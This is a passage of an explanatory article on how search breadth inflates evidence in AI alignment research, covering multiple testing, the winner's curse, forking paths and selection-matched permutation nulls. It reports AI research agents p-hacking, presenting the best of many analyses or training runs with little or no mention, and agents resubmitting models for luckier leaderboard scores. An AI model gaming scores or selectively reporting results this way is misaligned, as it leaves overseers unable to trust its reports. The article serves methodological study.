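# How the breadth of a search inflates evidence in AI alignment research

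## Why the best result of a wide search overstates the evidence

The more places a researcher examines, the more likely a striking result is to appear in at least one of them. This is called the look-elsewhere effect. The name comes from particle physics, where a new particle could turn up at any mass in a wide range. Statisticians study the same problem under the names multiple testing and selective inference. The effect matters in AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend, because much of the work involves trying many interventions on a model and reporting the one that did best.

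Suppose a researcher wants a language model to refuse a certain kind of request more often than its usual 50% of the time. The researcher draws 100 random directions in the space of the model's activations, which are the numbers passed between its layers. The researcher then adds each direction to the activations while the model answers 100 fresh requests, and counts the refusals. If none of the directions has any effect, chance alone will still move each refusal rate by about 5 percentage points either way, and the best of the 100 directions will on average show a rate of 62 or 63%. A textbook test of that one direction gives a p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if the direction had no effect) of about 0.006. A reader who isn't told about the other 99 directions will conclude that this one makes the model refuse more often.

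*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compared vectors built to carry information about a language with random vectors of the same length, on maths problems in 12 languages. The random vectors scored 62.43 and the real ones 65.87. The paper notes that a search over layers, strengths and positions can partly adapt even a random vector to the task. The real vectors scored higher in 10 of the 12 languages, so they do seem to carry some information, but the fair measure of it is their lead of about 3.4 points over the random vectors.

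Random directions can also have real effects, since adding any vector disturbs the model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the rate of the measured behaviour by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 at double that strength. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions gave modest gains on some tasks and failed on others. A steering result therefore has to exceed both what chance would produce and the usual effect of adding an arbitrary vector.

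Researchers seldom choose directions at random. They usually build a steering vector, a direction added to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour, from contrasting examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) built each vector from the differences in activations across 250 pairs of prompts. Researchers also search for parts of a model, such as attention heads and circuits. An attention head is a small unit inside a layer that carries information from one position in the text to another, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Other researchers work from outside the model, searching for jailbreaks, which are prompts or procedures that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. They score jailbreaks by attack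 success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds under a stated rule for counting attempts. A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether a response counts as a success.

All of these leave room to choose among candidates, settings, attempts and analyses. Search breadth is the number and variety of options from which a reported result was, or could have been, chosen.

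### The arithmetic of many tries

Let *a* be the chance that one test gives a false positive, meaning a "significant" result with no effect behind it. The chance that it gives none is 1 − *a*. If *K* tests are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *a*) multiplied by itself *K* times, and so

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*K*.

With the customary *a* = 0.05 and 20 tests, this comes to 64%. A stricter threshold reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *On methods for correcting for the look-elsewhere effect*, Algeri, van Dyk and colleagues (2016) work through 50 independent tests at the physicists' "five sigma" level (five standard deviations on the normal curve). Each test has a false-positive chance of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of at least one false positive across all 50 is 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to 4.18 sigma. When *a* is this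 small, the formula gives almost exactly *K* times *a*.

The best score also tends to grow with the number of candidates, *K*. A candidate with no effect has a standard normal score when the score is measured in units of its own standard error. The highest of *K* such scores is below *x* only if all *K* are, which has probability Φ(*x*)^*K*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single standard normal score falls below *x*. The mean of this distribution is the expected maximum. The last column of the table converts it to points for the refusal example, where one standard error is 5 points.

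| Candidates, none with any effect | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 | Expected highest score | Apparent gain in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 9.3 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.51 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.24 | 16.2 points |

The growth is slow, roughly proportional to the square root of the logarithm of *K*, because the tail of the normal curve thins out so fast. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.7 of a standard error. A score of 2.5 is very weak evidence after a search of 100 candidates, but a score of 8 would still be strong evidence after any search that a laboratory could plausibly run, provided that the standard error is right.

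Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express the loss as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a convincing result is when the effect is real than when it is absent. In their illustrative figures, a convincing result turns up 90% of the time when the effect is real and 2% of the time when it is absent, so a single try gives a ratio of 45. Suppose the researcher instead makes 20 independent tries and shows the best, which looks the same on the page as a result from a single try. The probability of a convincing result when there is no effect is then 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, and the ratio drops to 3 at most.

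The same figures illustrate the winner's curse, in which a candidate picked for its high score tends to score lower on fresh data. A measured score is the true effect plus noise, so picking the highest score favours candidates whose noise happened to be positive. In the refusal example, the whole 12.5-point gain is noise, so the winning direction should show no gain on average in a second run.

The winner's curse also applies when some effects are real. Suppose the true effects of the 100 directions vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, the same as the noise. The best measured gain will then average about 17.7 points. For normal distributions, the real share of a measured gain is on average the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance. Here that is one half, so the same direction should gain about 8.9 points on fresh data. If the researcher had used 400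 requests per direction instead of 100, the noise would halve, the best gain would average 14.0 points, and 11.2 of them would be real. The direction that wins a search may well be a good candidate, but its measured gain is still a poor estimate of its true effect.

### Local and global p-values

Particle physicists distinguish between local and global p-values. The local p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong at one place fixed in advance, assuming the claimed effect is absent (the null). The global p-value is the probability, under the same assumption, of such a result in at least one of the places searched. The trials factor is the global p-value divided by the local one.

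For the Higgs boson, the ATLAS experiment at CERN reported a local significance of 5.9 sigma and a global one of 5.1 over the range from 110 to 600 GeV. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, give the p-values as 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Their ratio, the trials factor, is about 100. The Higgs evidence was still strong after this correction, but many earlier discoveries would not have survived one that large. In 1968 Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that his field's histograms produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year, enough for chance to produce several four-sigma bumps and hundreds of three-sigma ones. Grosso and colleagues also retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred signal-free simulated ones. The first physicist to try it saw a significant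 signal in two of the simulated histograms and none in the real data.

A mass range is continuous, so there is no obvious *K* to put into the formula. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, solved this with an earlier result by the statistician R. B. Davies. Let *q* measure how badly the data at a given mass fit the assumption of no signal, and plot it across the whole range. The curve can rise above a level *c* in only two ways: it starts above *c* at the lower edge, or it crosses *c* from below at least once. The chance of at least one crossing cannot exceed the expected number of crossings, *E*[*N*(*c*)]. Therefore

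P(highest *q* > *c*) ≤ P(*q* at one fixed mass > *c*) + *E*[*N*(*c*)].

The left side is the global p-value and the first term on the right is the local one. At five sigma, crossings are so rare that direct simulation would take some ten million runs. Davies's theory supplies the way out, because it fixes how the expected number falls as *c* rises. With one unknown signal strength the rule is *E*[*N*(*c*)] = *E*[*N*(*c*₀)] × e^(−(*c* − *c*₀)/2), so it is enough to count crossings at a low level *c*₀, where they are common, and extrapolate. In their worked example Gross and Vitells counted 4.34 crossings on average over 100 simulations. That corresponds to about 5.6 effectively independent search regions, and to a trials factor of roughly 22 at three sigma and 36 at five. (Their abstract words the ratio the other way round, as local over global, but their formula is global over local.)

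The example also shows why correlated candidates count as fewer than *K* trials. Suppose a physicist tests that range at a thousand closely spaced masses. Two masses closer together than the width of the expected bump draw on nearly the same events, so a chance excess raises both results, and the second test adds little chance of a false positive. As Algeri and colleagues point out, a correction that multiplies by the number of grid points depends on how finely the analyst happened to divide the range. Multiplying the smallest p-value by *K*, the Bonferroni correction, gives a valid upper limit whatever the correlations, but it can be far too severe when many candidates are near-duplicates. The same applies to steering vectors that point in almost the same direction and are tested on the same prompts.

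The bound itself is harder to apply to AI, because it needs a statistic that varies smoothly along the search range and has a known distribution at each point. A sweep over steering strengths might qualify, but a list of attention heads or jailbreak prompts doesn't, because it has no continuous range. For test statistics that break the assumptions, Grosso and colleagues fall back on Bonferroni or on repeatedly running the full analysis on simulated data without a signal, which amounts to a selection-matched null.

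### Forking paths

So far the researcher has actually run many tests. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem can arise after only one. They distinguish four procedures, writing *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for choices such as which cases to exclude or which subgroup to compare:

1. One test that follows uniquely from the question, *T*(*y*).
2. One test picked from several possible ones before seeing the data, *T*(*y*; φ).
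3. One test whose details depend on the data, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)). With different data the researcher would have run a different test.
4. Fishing: several tests on the same data, with only the best one reported, *T*(*y*; φ_best(*y*)).

The search through random directions was fishing. Gelman and Loken think that outright fishing is uncommon and that most researchers run a single test that depends on the data, while believing they chose it in advance. For example, a researcher might test one steering vector once and see refusals rise on requests about weapons but not on requests about fraud. The researcher then decides that weapons are the natural test case, drops a few garbled prompts, and runs one comparison, which is significant. If refusals had risen on the fraud requests instead, the paper would have been about fraud. A p-value describes how often a procedure would give such a result across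 other possible data sets, and the procedure here includes choosing the topic after seeing the data.

Gelman and Loken's best-known case is Daryl Bem's 2011 experiment on extrasensory perception, in which 100 students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01). They did no better than chance with other pictures. Gelman and Loken accept Bem's account that the hypothesis came before the data. But success with the other pictures, in one sex only, or in the second half of the session would have supported the same scientific hypothesis just as well, so it matched many statistical hypotheses.

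They prefer a second experiment with the analysis fixed beforehand, and they cite researchers who repeated their own study this way. Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl had found that political extremists were more inclined to see shades of grey as black or white. An estimate based on that first result gave the repeat a 99% chance of reaching statistical significance, but its p-value was 0.59.

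*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), a shorter version of the same argument, equates the effect of forking paths on the error rate with that of deliberate fishing. The psychologist Mark Rubin's *An Evaluation of Four Solutions to the Forking Paths Problem* (2017) gives an example in which three yes-or-no choices make eight possible tests, and eight tests at 0.05 give an error rate of 33.66%. Both the comparison and the figure are better read as worst cases. Rubin's figure treats the eight tests as independent, although they share most of their data, and assumes that the researcher ends up on a significant path whenever there is one. If the choice at each fork has nothing to do with the result, as when someone drops prompts for bad formatting without seeing how the model answered them, the single test keeps its 5% error rate. The inflation depends on how closely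 the choices track the outcome, and in the steering example they track it completely.

### Rubin's objection

Rubin has since gone further, arguing in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) that an error rate belongs to the inference a researcher reports, whatever search came before it. Suppose a researcher runs 20 tests and reports only the 13th. The 64% figure is the chance of wrongly rejecting the joint hypothesis that all 20 effects are absent. But the researcher made a claim only about the 13th effect, and the test of that effect, taken alone, still has a 5% false positive rate. Rubin compares this to testing 20 athletes for drugs, where searching for the one positive result and publicising it doesn't make that athlete's test any less accurate.

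The philosopher Deborah Mayo, Rubin's main opponent here, replies that a result should be judged by how well the whole procedure could have exposed a mistake. If a search through 20 tests usually turns up something impressive by chance, an impressive result is no reassurance. Rubin answers that this confuses the probability for a group of tests with the probability for a single test in the group.

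Rubin is right on the narrow point of logic that someone who tests 20 vectors for 20 unrelated behaviours and reports all 20 results need not correct each one for the others. But the athlete comparison also shows the problem with reporting only positives. If all 20 athletes are clean and the test wrongly flags 5% of clean athletes, 64% of such batches will still contain at least one positive, and every one of those positives is false. A reader who hears only about positives needs to know how many tests were run.

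Many claims in alignment research are also joint hypotheses by Rubin's own classification. For example, "Our method finds a direction that controls refusal" is true if any of the candidates works, so the error rate for the whole family applies. Rubin also concedes that unreported null results can bias the broader scientific claim when they are relevant to it and count as evidence of absence. The dispute doesn't affect the winner's curse, which concerns the size of the effect and doesn't depend on an error rate.

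Rubin's one strong practical argument is that a researcher who keeps going until something works would have stopped at a different point with different data, so there is no fixed value of *K* to put in the formula. This is a good reason to distrust simple corrections for an open-ended search, but it hardly justifies taking the uncorrected number at face value.

Bayesian methods must also account for the search. In 2017 Rubin also suggested replacing long-run error rates with these methods, because they consider only the data in hand. Gelman and Loken note that a proper Bayesian analysis must use all the data, not only the highlighted comparison. Grosso and colleagues show that a Bayesian who does not know where the signal lies has to spread the prior probability over the whole range, which lowers the evidence by a factor of about the range divided by the width of the peak. To leading order,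 this penalty matches the trials factor.

### Modelling all the comparisons together

In a blog post, *Forking paths come from choices in data processing*, Gelman (2018) recommends presenting all the relevant comparisons, ideally in a multilevel model. He prefers this to a single preregistered test (one filed publicly before the data come in) or a stricter threshold for the most extreme result. A multilevel model treats the candidates as members of one population, estimates how much their true effects vary, and pulls each measured score towards the common average, more strongly when the score is noisier.

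In the refusal example, the 100 scores would scatter by about 5 points, which is what noise alone produces. The model would therefore estimate that the true effects hardly differ, and would shrink the winner's 12.5 points to almost nothing. In the version with real effects, it would shrink the winner's 17.7 points to about 8.9, which is what fresh data should show.

A Bonferroni correction for 100 candidates requires a p-value below 0.0005, or a gain of at least 16.5 points. This threshold excludes nearly all the false positives, but it leaves the estimates unchanged, and the few candidates that pass are the ones with the most exaggerated scores. The multilevel model is more useful for choosing a vector or judging how large an effect is.

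Shrinking the estimates with a statistical model requires the researcher to keep and report every score, including the failures. Gelman and Loken acknowledge that the results can depend heavily on the model's assumptions when the comparisons are few or highly structured. In a search for mechanisms, the assumed distribution of effects is particularly important. If 99 directions do nothing and one works, a model that assumes the effects follow a bell curve will shrink the one real effect too far. A distribution with heavier tails helps, though 100 noisy scores may not contain enough information to choose between the two.

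## State the claim and count what was searched

How much a wide search weakens a result depends on what the researcher claims from it. Suppose a model has instructions to keep a password secret. A team writes 500 prompts to extract it, runs each one 20 times, and picks the prompt that succeeded most often. From this search the team could make four kinds of claim:

- An existence claim is that a particular input produced a particular output at least once. For example, this prompt got the password out of this model.
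- A rate claim is about how often something happens. For example, this prompt works 35% of the time.
- A comparison claim ranks one thing above another. For example, this prompt works better than the best published one.
- A mechanism claim gives part of the model a job. For example, a certain attention head keeps the password secret.

Searching more prompts doesn't weaken a verified claim that a prompt with a given effect exists. If the claim is that some prompt makes a model reveal a password, anyone can compare the output with the password, and a match is just as real after five million prompts as after one. Verification matters because a larger search gives the judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge mistakes 1% of refusals for successes, 10,000 refusals will yield about 100 false successes.

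The rate claim is much weaker. If all 500 prompts really work 10% of the time, the best of them will typically succeed in about 7 of its 20 runs, an observed rate of 35%. In fresh runs, its success rate would fall back to about 10%.

A comparison depends on how many candidates the team tried on each side. The highest-scoring of 500 equally good candidates will on average score about 3 standard errors above its true level. A rival scored only once has no such advantage, so it will usually lose even if it is just as good.

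Claims about mechanisms have the same problem. A team that tests 1,000 attention heads and reports the one with the largest effect will overstate that effect. The team also tends to decide what the head does after looking at it. If it would have been just as willing to say that the head detects passwords, follows instructions or recognises strangers, those descriptions also add to the breadth of the search.

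A sentence such as "our attack breaks the model" could express any of the first three claims. Before counting, the researcher should write the claim as one sentence that names the model, the inputs, the outcome, the judge and any rival. The count then covers the choices that could have changed the result it states.

### What to count

The aim is to count every result that the team could have reported in place of the one it did report. There are seven places to look:

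1. Candidates scored. These include every prompt, vector, component or training method that received a score, even if the team soon gave up on it.
2. Settings swept, such as layers, steering strengths and sampling temperatures.
3. Metrics and judges tried on the same responses.
4. Prompts rewritten after someone saw results, including the test questions and the judge's instructions.
5. Seeds, meaning repeat runs with new random numbers, if the paper gives the best run instead of the average.
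6. Runs dropped after someone saw their scores.
7. Analyses that the team would have run on other data, such as a subgroup it would have turned to if the overall result had been flat.

The last item is easy to forget, and it affects ordinary tuning. A researcher who tries 8 layers at one strength, and then 4 more strengths at the best layer, has scored only 12 settings. But with different noise, another layer might have scored best in the first round, so the final result could have come from any of 40 combinations.

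No checklist will catch everything. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a study in which Bertran and colleagues tried to fit 1,120 items from AI agents' analyses into a fixed taxonomy, and about a third did not fit.

Some choices don't belong in the count, because choosing a candidate inflates its reported score only if luck in that score influenced the choice. Suppose a researcher picks one of 32 layers by how well its activations separate true statements from false ones, then measures refusals on unrelated prompts at that layer only. The refusal rate played no part in the choice, so choosing among 32 layers doesn't inflate it.

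A second measurement is often only partly independent of the search. In the earlier search through 100 useless directions, the best one appeared to add 12.5 points to the refusal rate. Suppose a researcher picks that direction using one judge's scores, then reports the rate from a second judge who read the same responses. If the noise in the two judges' scores has a correlation of *r*, the second judge's rate includes, on average, a fraction *r* of the inflation. With *r* = 0.8, the useless direction still appears to add 10 points. Testing it on a fresh set of requests would remove the inflation entirely.

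### Why the raw count can mislead

Overlapping candidates inflate the highest score less than the same number of independent candidates would. If the noise in every pair of candidates has a correlation of *r*, the expected highest score is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With 100 candidates and *r* = 0.9, it falls from 2.51 standard errors to 0.79, slightly less than three independent candidates would give. The effective number of trials is the number of independent candidates that would inflate the highest score by the same amount.

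A researcher can estimate *r* by comparing candidates question by question, since two that succeed and fail on the same questions have a correlation near 1. The effective number also grows as the result becomes more extreme. Near-duplicates rarely differ by much, but when the threshold is very high, even small differences give each of them some extra chance of passing it. The trials factor in Gross and Vitells's physics example also grew with the significance level.

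Adaptive search, in which each try uses the results of earlier ones, can explore far more than the number of tries suggests. Suppose 100 lie detectors classify 400 transcripts, half of them deceptive, and every detector guesses at random. The best one will score about 56%. The researcher then builds one more detector, which takes a majority vote of the first 100 after reversing the verdicts of those that scored below 50%. Each voter is now right slightly more than half the time on these transcripts, and the vote combines these small advantages. The new detector will score about 65%, although it is still guessing and will score 50% on new transcripts. This search scored only 101 candidates, but independent guessing would need more than a billion tries to reach 65%.

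Few researchers would do this deliberately, but anyone who combines features of the top entries on a leaderboard is doing something similar, because some of those features are there by luck.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) measured how bias builds up in such a search. The researchers gave AI agents opposing beliefs on disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, seeing all its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups' average estimates hardly differed in the first round, but the gap widened over the rounds and again when the agents chose what to report. On the immigration question it reached 0.020. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any link between immigration and attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained,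 which only the agents' choices can explain.

### Teams, unpublished failures and AI agents

Researchers can count their own tests honestly and still understate how much was searched. If 20 research groups each test one useless idea, the risk of a false positive is the same as when one researcher runs 20 tests, but a group that gets one will report only its own single test. Readers who know that many groups have worked on the same problem should allow for unpublished failures, though they usually have to guess how many there were.

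AI research agents make both problems worse because they can search with little effort and often keep no record of it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that tries many tests, metrics or seeds and presents the one that clears a threshold is p-hacking, whether or not it internally represents doing so. The survey adds that typical systems don't record the comparisons they discard.

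Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, tested how often agents report a significant result when there is no real effect. They simulated an employment programme that had no effect, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, each measured twice, and asked agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%. Testing each of the 18 measures once would give at least one false positive about 60% of the time if they were independent, so the higher rates suggest that agents also searched through subgroups and model specifications. The individual tests were sound, since the programs that the agents had written gave significant results only 4.1 to 5.9% of the time on new data with no effect.

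Some agents tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't restore the error rate because the list of tests itself depended on the data. Gunsilius and his co-authors instead reset the agent, gave it random subsamples of the data, and recorded how often it chose the same analysis again. They divided the selection rate on subsamples where that analysis looked good by the overall selection rate. The result is a multiplier for the reported p-value, much like a trials factor. Its median for GPT-6-Luna on the simulated data was 19. The correction brought false positives down to 5.1%.

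The method has drawbacks. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 points, the corrected test detected an effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test fixed in advance. In 19 of 99 cases, the method produced no estimate because the agent never chose its original analysis again. The method also assumes a fixed prompt, so it can't account for a person who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results.

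The same behaviour appears in machine learning research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents asked to invent a new training technique achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human-invented one. According to the summary of the experiment in *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection that the task didn't allow.

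Agents don't always do this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no sign of p-hacking or cherry-picking in two case studies, although 7 of 11 respondents had expected it. The agents began with marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Instructions probably explain part of the difference, since Gunsilius and his co-authors had asked their agents for something compelling. But that prompt also told the agents to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was, so fairly mild pressure was enough to produce the behaviour.

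It is hard to detect a search by reading the final report. AI reviewers found no major error in 86% of the reports that Miao and colleagues collected. The logs were more useful, because the researchers could use them to assemble 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question for about $100, then check where published human results fell among them. About 13.5% of the human results were in the most extreme 5%. Readers usually have to guess what a person's unrun analyses would have shown, but an agent can run many of them.

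### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which describes an unusually well-recorded search. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and posted it to a shared forum and leaderboard. The score combined three to five benchmarks and measured the improvement over the untrained model as a share of the improvement needed for a perfect result.

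The paper reports 1,601 methods, but its chart for individual faults shows between 44 and 221 methods per fault, for a total of 1,660. The discrepancy hardly changes the expected maximum, but it shows that even a logged search can have more than one count.

The raw number overstates the breadth of the search in one way and understates it in another. The methods overlapped heavily, and 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. But the search was also adaptive, since every agent could read and extend the others' code. When the researchers removed the forum in a single trial run, the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%.

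The agents also got extra tries without testing new ideas, by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and 26 of these were such resubmissions. One agent called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none became a reported result.

Chen and colleagues checked the winners in three ways, and each check had a different relation to the selection:

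| Evidence | Part it played in choosing the method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard benchmarks | Ranked all the methods | The best closed 26% to 96% of the gap |
| Held-out benchmark, hidden from the agents | None for the top leaderboard method; afterwards it decided which leading method went on to the other checks | The top method beat the untrained model on all ten faults |
| Petri, an audit in which one model invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour in another | None | Better than the untrained model on almost every fault and conversation length |
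| Models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger | None at that size, though the benchmark was the held-out one | The gains persisted |

If the methods did nothing, all ten would beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark only about once in 1,000 times. Together with the Petri results, this is good evidence that the methods have real effects, but not that the effects are as large as the leaderboard figures. Each benchmark had about 200 test examples on average. For a model that starts at 50% on three such benchmarks, the standard error of the combined score is about 4 points, so the best of 221 equally good methods would look about 11 points better than it is. Those 11 points would be a large part of the 26% for sycophancy, but a much smaller part of the 82% that the best deception method closed.

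The comparison with human researchers is weaker. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas, or about four per fault, and could not revise them. If all the methods were equally good, the best score among 150 would still exceed the best among four by about 1.6 standard errors on average. The paper acknowledges that its figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150, and it doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison.

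Petri was a fair test in this experiment because nobody had used it for selection. In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, using Petri scores to guide the search. The model trained on the best set scored 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the best of many tries, so it probably overstates how close that model came to the released one.

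### A worked count

Suppose a researcher reports a steering vector that makes a model less sycophantic. The unsteered model agrees with 50% of users' false statements, and the steered model agrees with 36% of 200 test statements. Taken alone, this result has a p-value of about 0.00005. The project notes record how the researcher got it.

| What the researcher did | Change to the count | Running total |
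|---|---|---|
| Picked 8 of 32 layers using unrelated data | None | – |
| Tried vectors from 3 sets of examples at 8 layers and 5 strengths | 3 × 8 × 5 | 120 |
| Excluded 20 settings that produced garbled text, under a rule fixed beforehand | − 20 | 100 |
| Was disappointed, reworded the test statements and repeated the sweep | × 2 | 200 |
| Scored all responses with both a keyword rule and a model judge | × 2 | 400 |
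| Reran the top five settings with two more seeds and kept the best run | + 5 × 2 × 2 | 420 |
| Threw out six runs because their scores looked wrong | None, as they still count | 420 |
| Learned that a colleague had tried 30 system prompts, any of which the team would have published if it had worked | + 30 × 2 | 480 |
| Would have reported one of three topics if the overall rate had not moved | × 4 | 1,920 |

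Multiplying the p-value by 1,920 gives just under 0.1. This correction is probably too harsh, because many of the candidates overlap. Suppose that, question by question, neighbouring layers and strengths give nearly the same answers and the two judges almost always agree. Grouping the near-duplicates might leave 15 distinct candidates. With four ways to report each one, the multiplier would be 60 and the corrected p-value would be 0.003.

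Near-duplicates act more like separate tries when the result is this extreme, so 60 is too low. Even 1,920 could be too low, because the researcher reworded the statements after seeing the first sweep and might have reworded them differently. If no candidate had any effect, the best of 60 independent tries would still show a reduction of about 8 points on average, and the best of 1,920 about 12. Most of the reported 14 points could therefore be luck. To find out, the researcher would have to rerun the whole search with the effect removed, or test the winning vector on new statements.

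## Build a null that repeats the whole search

The worked count above left the corrected p-value anywhere between 0.003 and 0.1, depending on how much the candidates overlapped. A researcher who can rerun the search doesn't need to estimate that overlap. They can remove the claimed effect from the data, repeat the same search many times, and see how well the winner usually scores when there is nothing to find. The winning scores form a selection-matched null. Overlapping candidates and adaptive choices need no separate correction because every rerun includes them.

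Many papers instead use a fixed-pipeline null, which tests only the candidate already chosen and so leaves out the search. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) attributes the look-elsewhere effect to this kind of mismatch, in which a statistic found by searching is compared with a null distribution for a single place fixed in advance.

### The algorithm

1. Write down the full analysis *A*, which starts from the raw data and ends with the one number the paper reports. *A* includes every step that uses the outcome, such as filtering, tuning, choosing a layer and picking the best candidate.
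2. Run *A* on the real data. Call the result *T*.
3. Remove the claimed effect by a randomisation, for example by shuffling the labels that mark transcripts as deceptive or honest.
4. Run *A* from the start on the randomised data and let it pick a new winner. Carry nothing over from the real run.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 *B* times, with a fresh randomisation each time.
6. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of null results at least as large as *T*) / (*B* + 1).

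Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, sets out the method in this form for studies that predict people's health from phone and wristband data.

The 100 useless lie detectors from the previous section show what step 4 contributes. They guessed at random on 400 transcripts, yet a majority vote built from them scored about 65%. With a fixed-pipeline null, the researcher would keep that vote unchanged and score it against shuffled labels, where it would average 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The real 65% would almost certainly beat all 999 shuffles, giving *p* = 0.001.

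To build a selection-matched null, the researcher shuffles the labels, checks again which detectors score below 50%, reverses those and takes a new vote. The new vote also scores about 65%, so the real result looks ordinary, with a p-value typically near 0.5. The researcher doesn't have to estimate how many independent tries the search was equivalent to.

When *A* ends by taking the highest of many scores, rerunning it on shuffled data is a maximum-statistic permutation test. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a brain-imaging paper, explains why the maximum is enough. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the highest score passes the threshold, so a threshold that the highest null score passes 5% of the time keeps the chance of any false positive at 5%. The researcher has to apply the same shuffle to every candidate to preserve the overlap between candidates in the real data.

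### Why the p-value is valid

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that if the claimed effect is absent, the real dataset was no more likely to arise than any of its randomised versions. For example, if deception leaves no trace in a model's activations, the real assignment of labels to activations was no more likely than any shuffled one.

The researcher runs the same *A* on the real dataset and on *B* randomised ones, which gives *B* + 1 results. If there is no effect, each result is equally likely to be the largest, so the real one will rank among the top *k* with a probability of at most *k*/(*B* + 1). With 99 randomised datasets, the real result will come first by luck at most once in 100 times. This holds whatever *A* does, even if it involves heavy tuning or an adaptive search, provided the researcher treats the real and randomised data identically, including the rule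 for setting random seeds.

*Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (2019) shows that the proof also depends on the randomisations forming a group. This means that the set includes leaving the data unchanged, that each randomisation can be undone by another in the set, and that applying any two in succession is equivalent to applying a single one from the set. Shuffling labels freely and flipping signs both meet this condition. Allowing only shuffles that move exactly half of the labels doesn't, because two of those in succession may move more or fewer than half.

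The 1 in the numerator counts the real dataset as one of its own possible randomisations. By the formula in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010), a researcher who makes 20 randomisations, leaves out the 1, divides the count by 20 and rejects at 0.05 will have a false positive rate of 9.5%. Leaving out the 1 can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays zero after any correction. In the paper's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would get a zero even if no gene had any effect.

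### How many reruns

The p-value is always a multiple of 1/(*B* + 1), so the number of reruns limits how small it can be.

| Reruns | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 99 | 0.01 |
| 999 | 0.001 |
| 20,479 | 0.00005 |

The last row is what a researcher would need to test 1,024 attention heads one by one with a Bonferroni correction. A maximum-statistic test covers all 1,024 at once, so even 19 reruns could give a p-value of 0.05 for the whole search. More reruns make the p-value less variable. For a p-value that would be 0.05 with unlimited reruns, the standard error is about 0.02 with 99 reruns and 0.007 with 999.

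Each rerun can take as much computation as the original search. In a physics example described by Grosso and colleagues, the CDF experiment searched 5,036 mass distributions and used on the order of 100,000 simulated experiments without a signal. Rerunning a search through a model's activations often takes much less computation, because the researcher can store the activations once and shuffle only the labels.

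*Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, reduces the computation further by using ridge regression. Ridge predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels, so most of the calculation is needed only once per layer. The paper estimates that 1,000 shuffles across 24 layers then take seconds on a laptop.

A search that trains a model for each candidate can take too long to repeat. Anthropic's automated researchers made 1,601 attempts of about 30 minutes each, so 99 reruns of their search would take roughly 79,000 hours of training. A team running such a search needs held-out data instead.

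### What happens when the null leaves out the selection

Alve simulated studies of 40 people in which the health outcome was unrelated to the sensor data. The analysis chose among one, four or eight prediction pipelines and reported the AUROC, which is the chance that a random person with the condition gets a higher score than a random person without it, and is 0.5 for guessing. Alve tested the same results against both kinds of null at a nominal 5% level.

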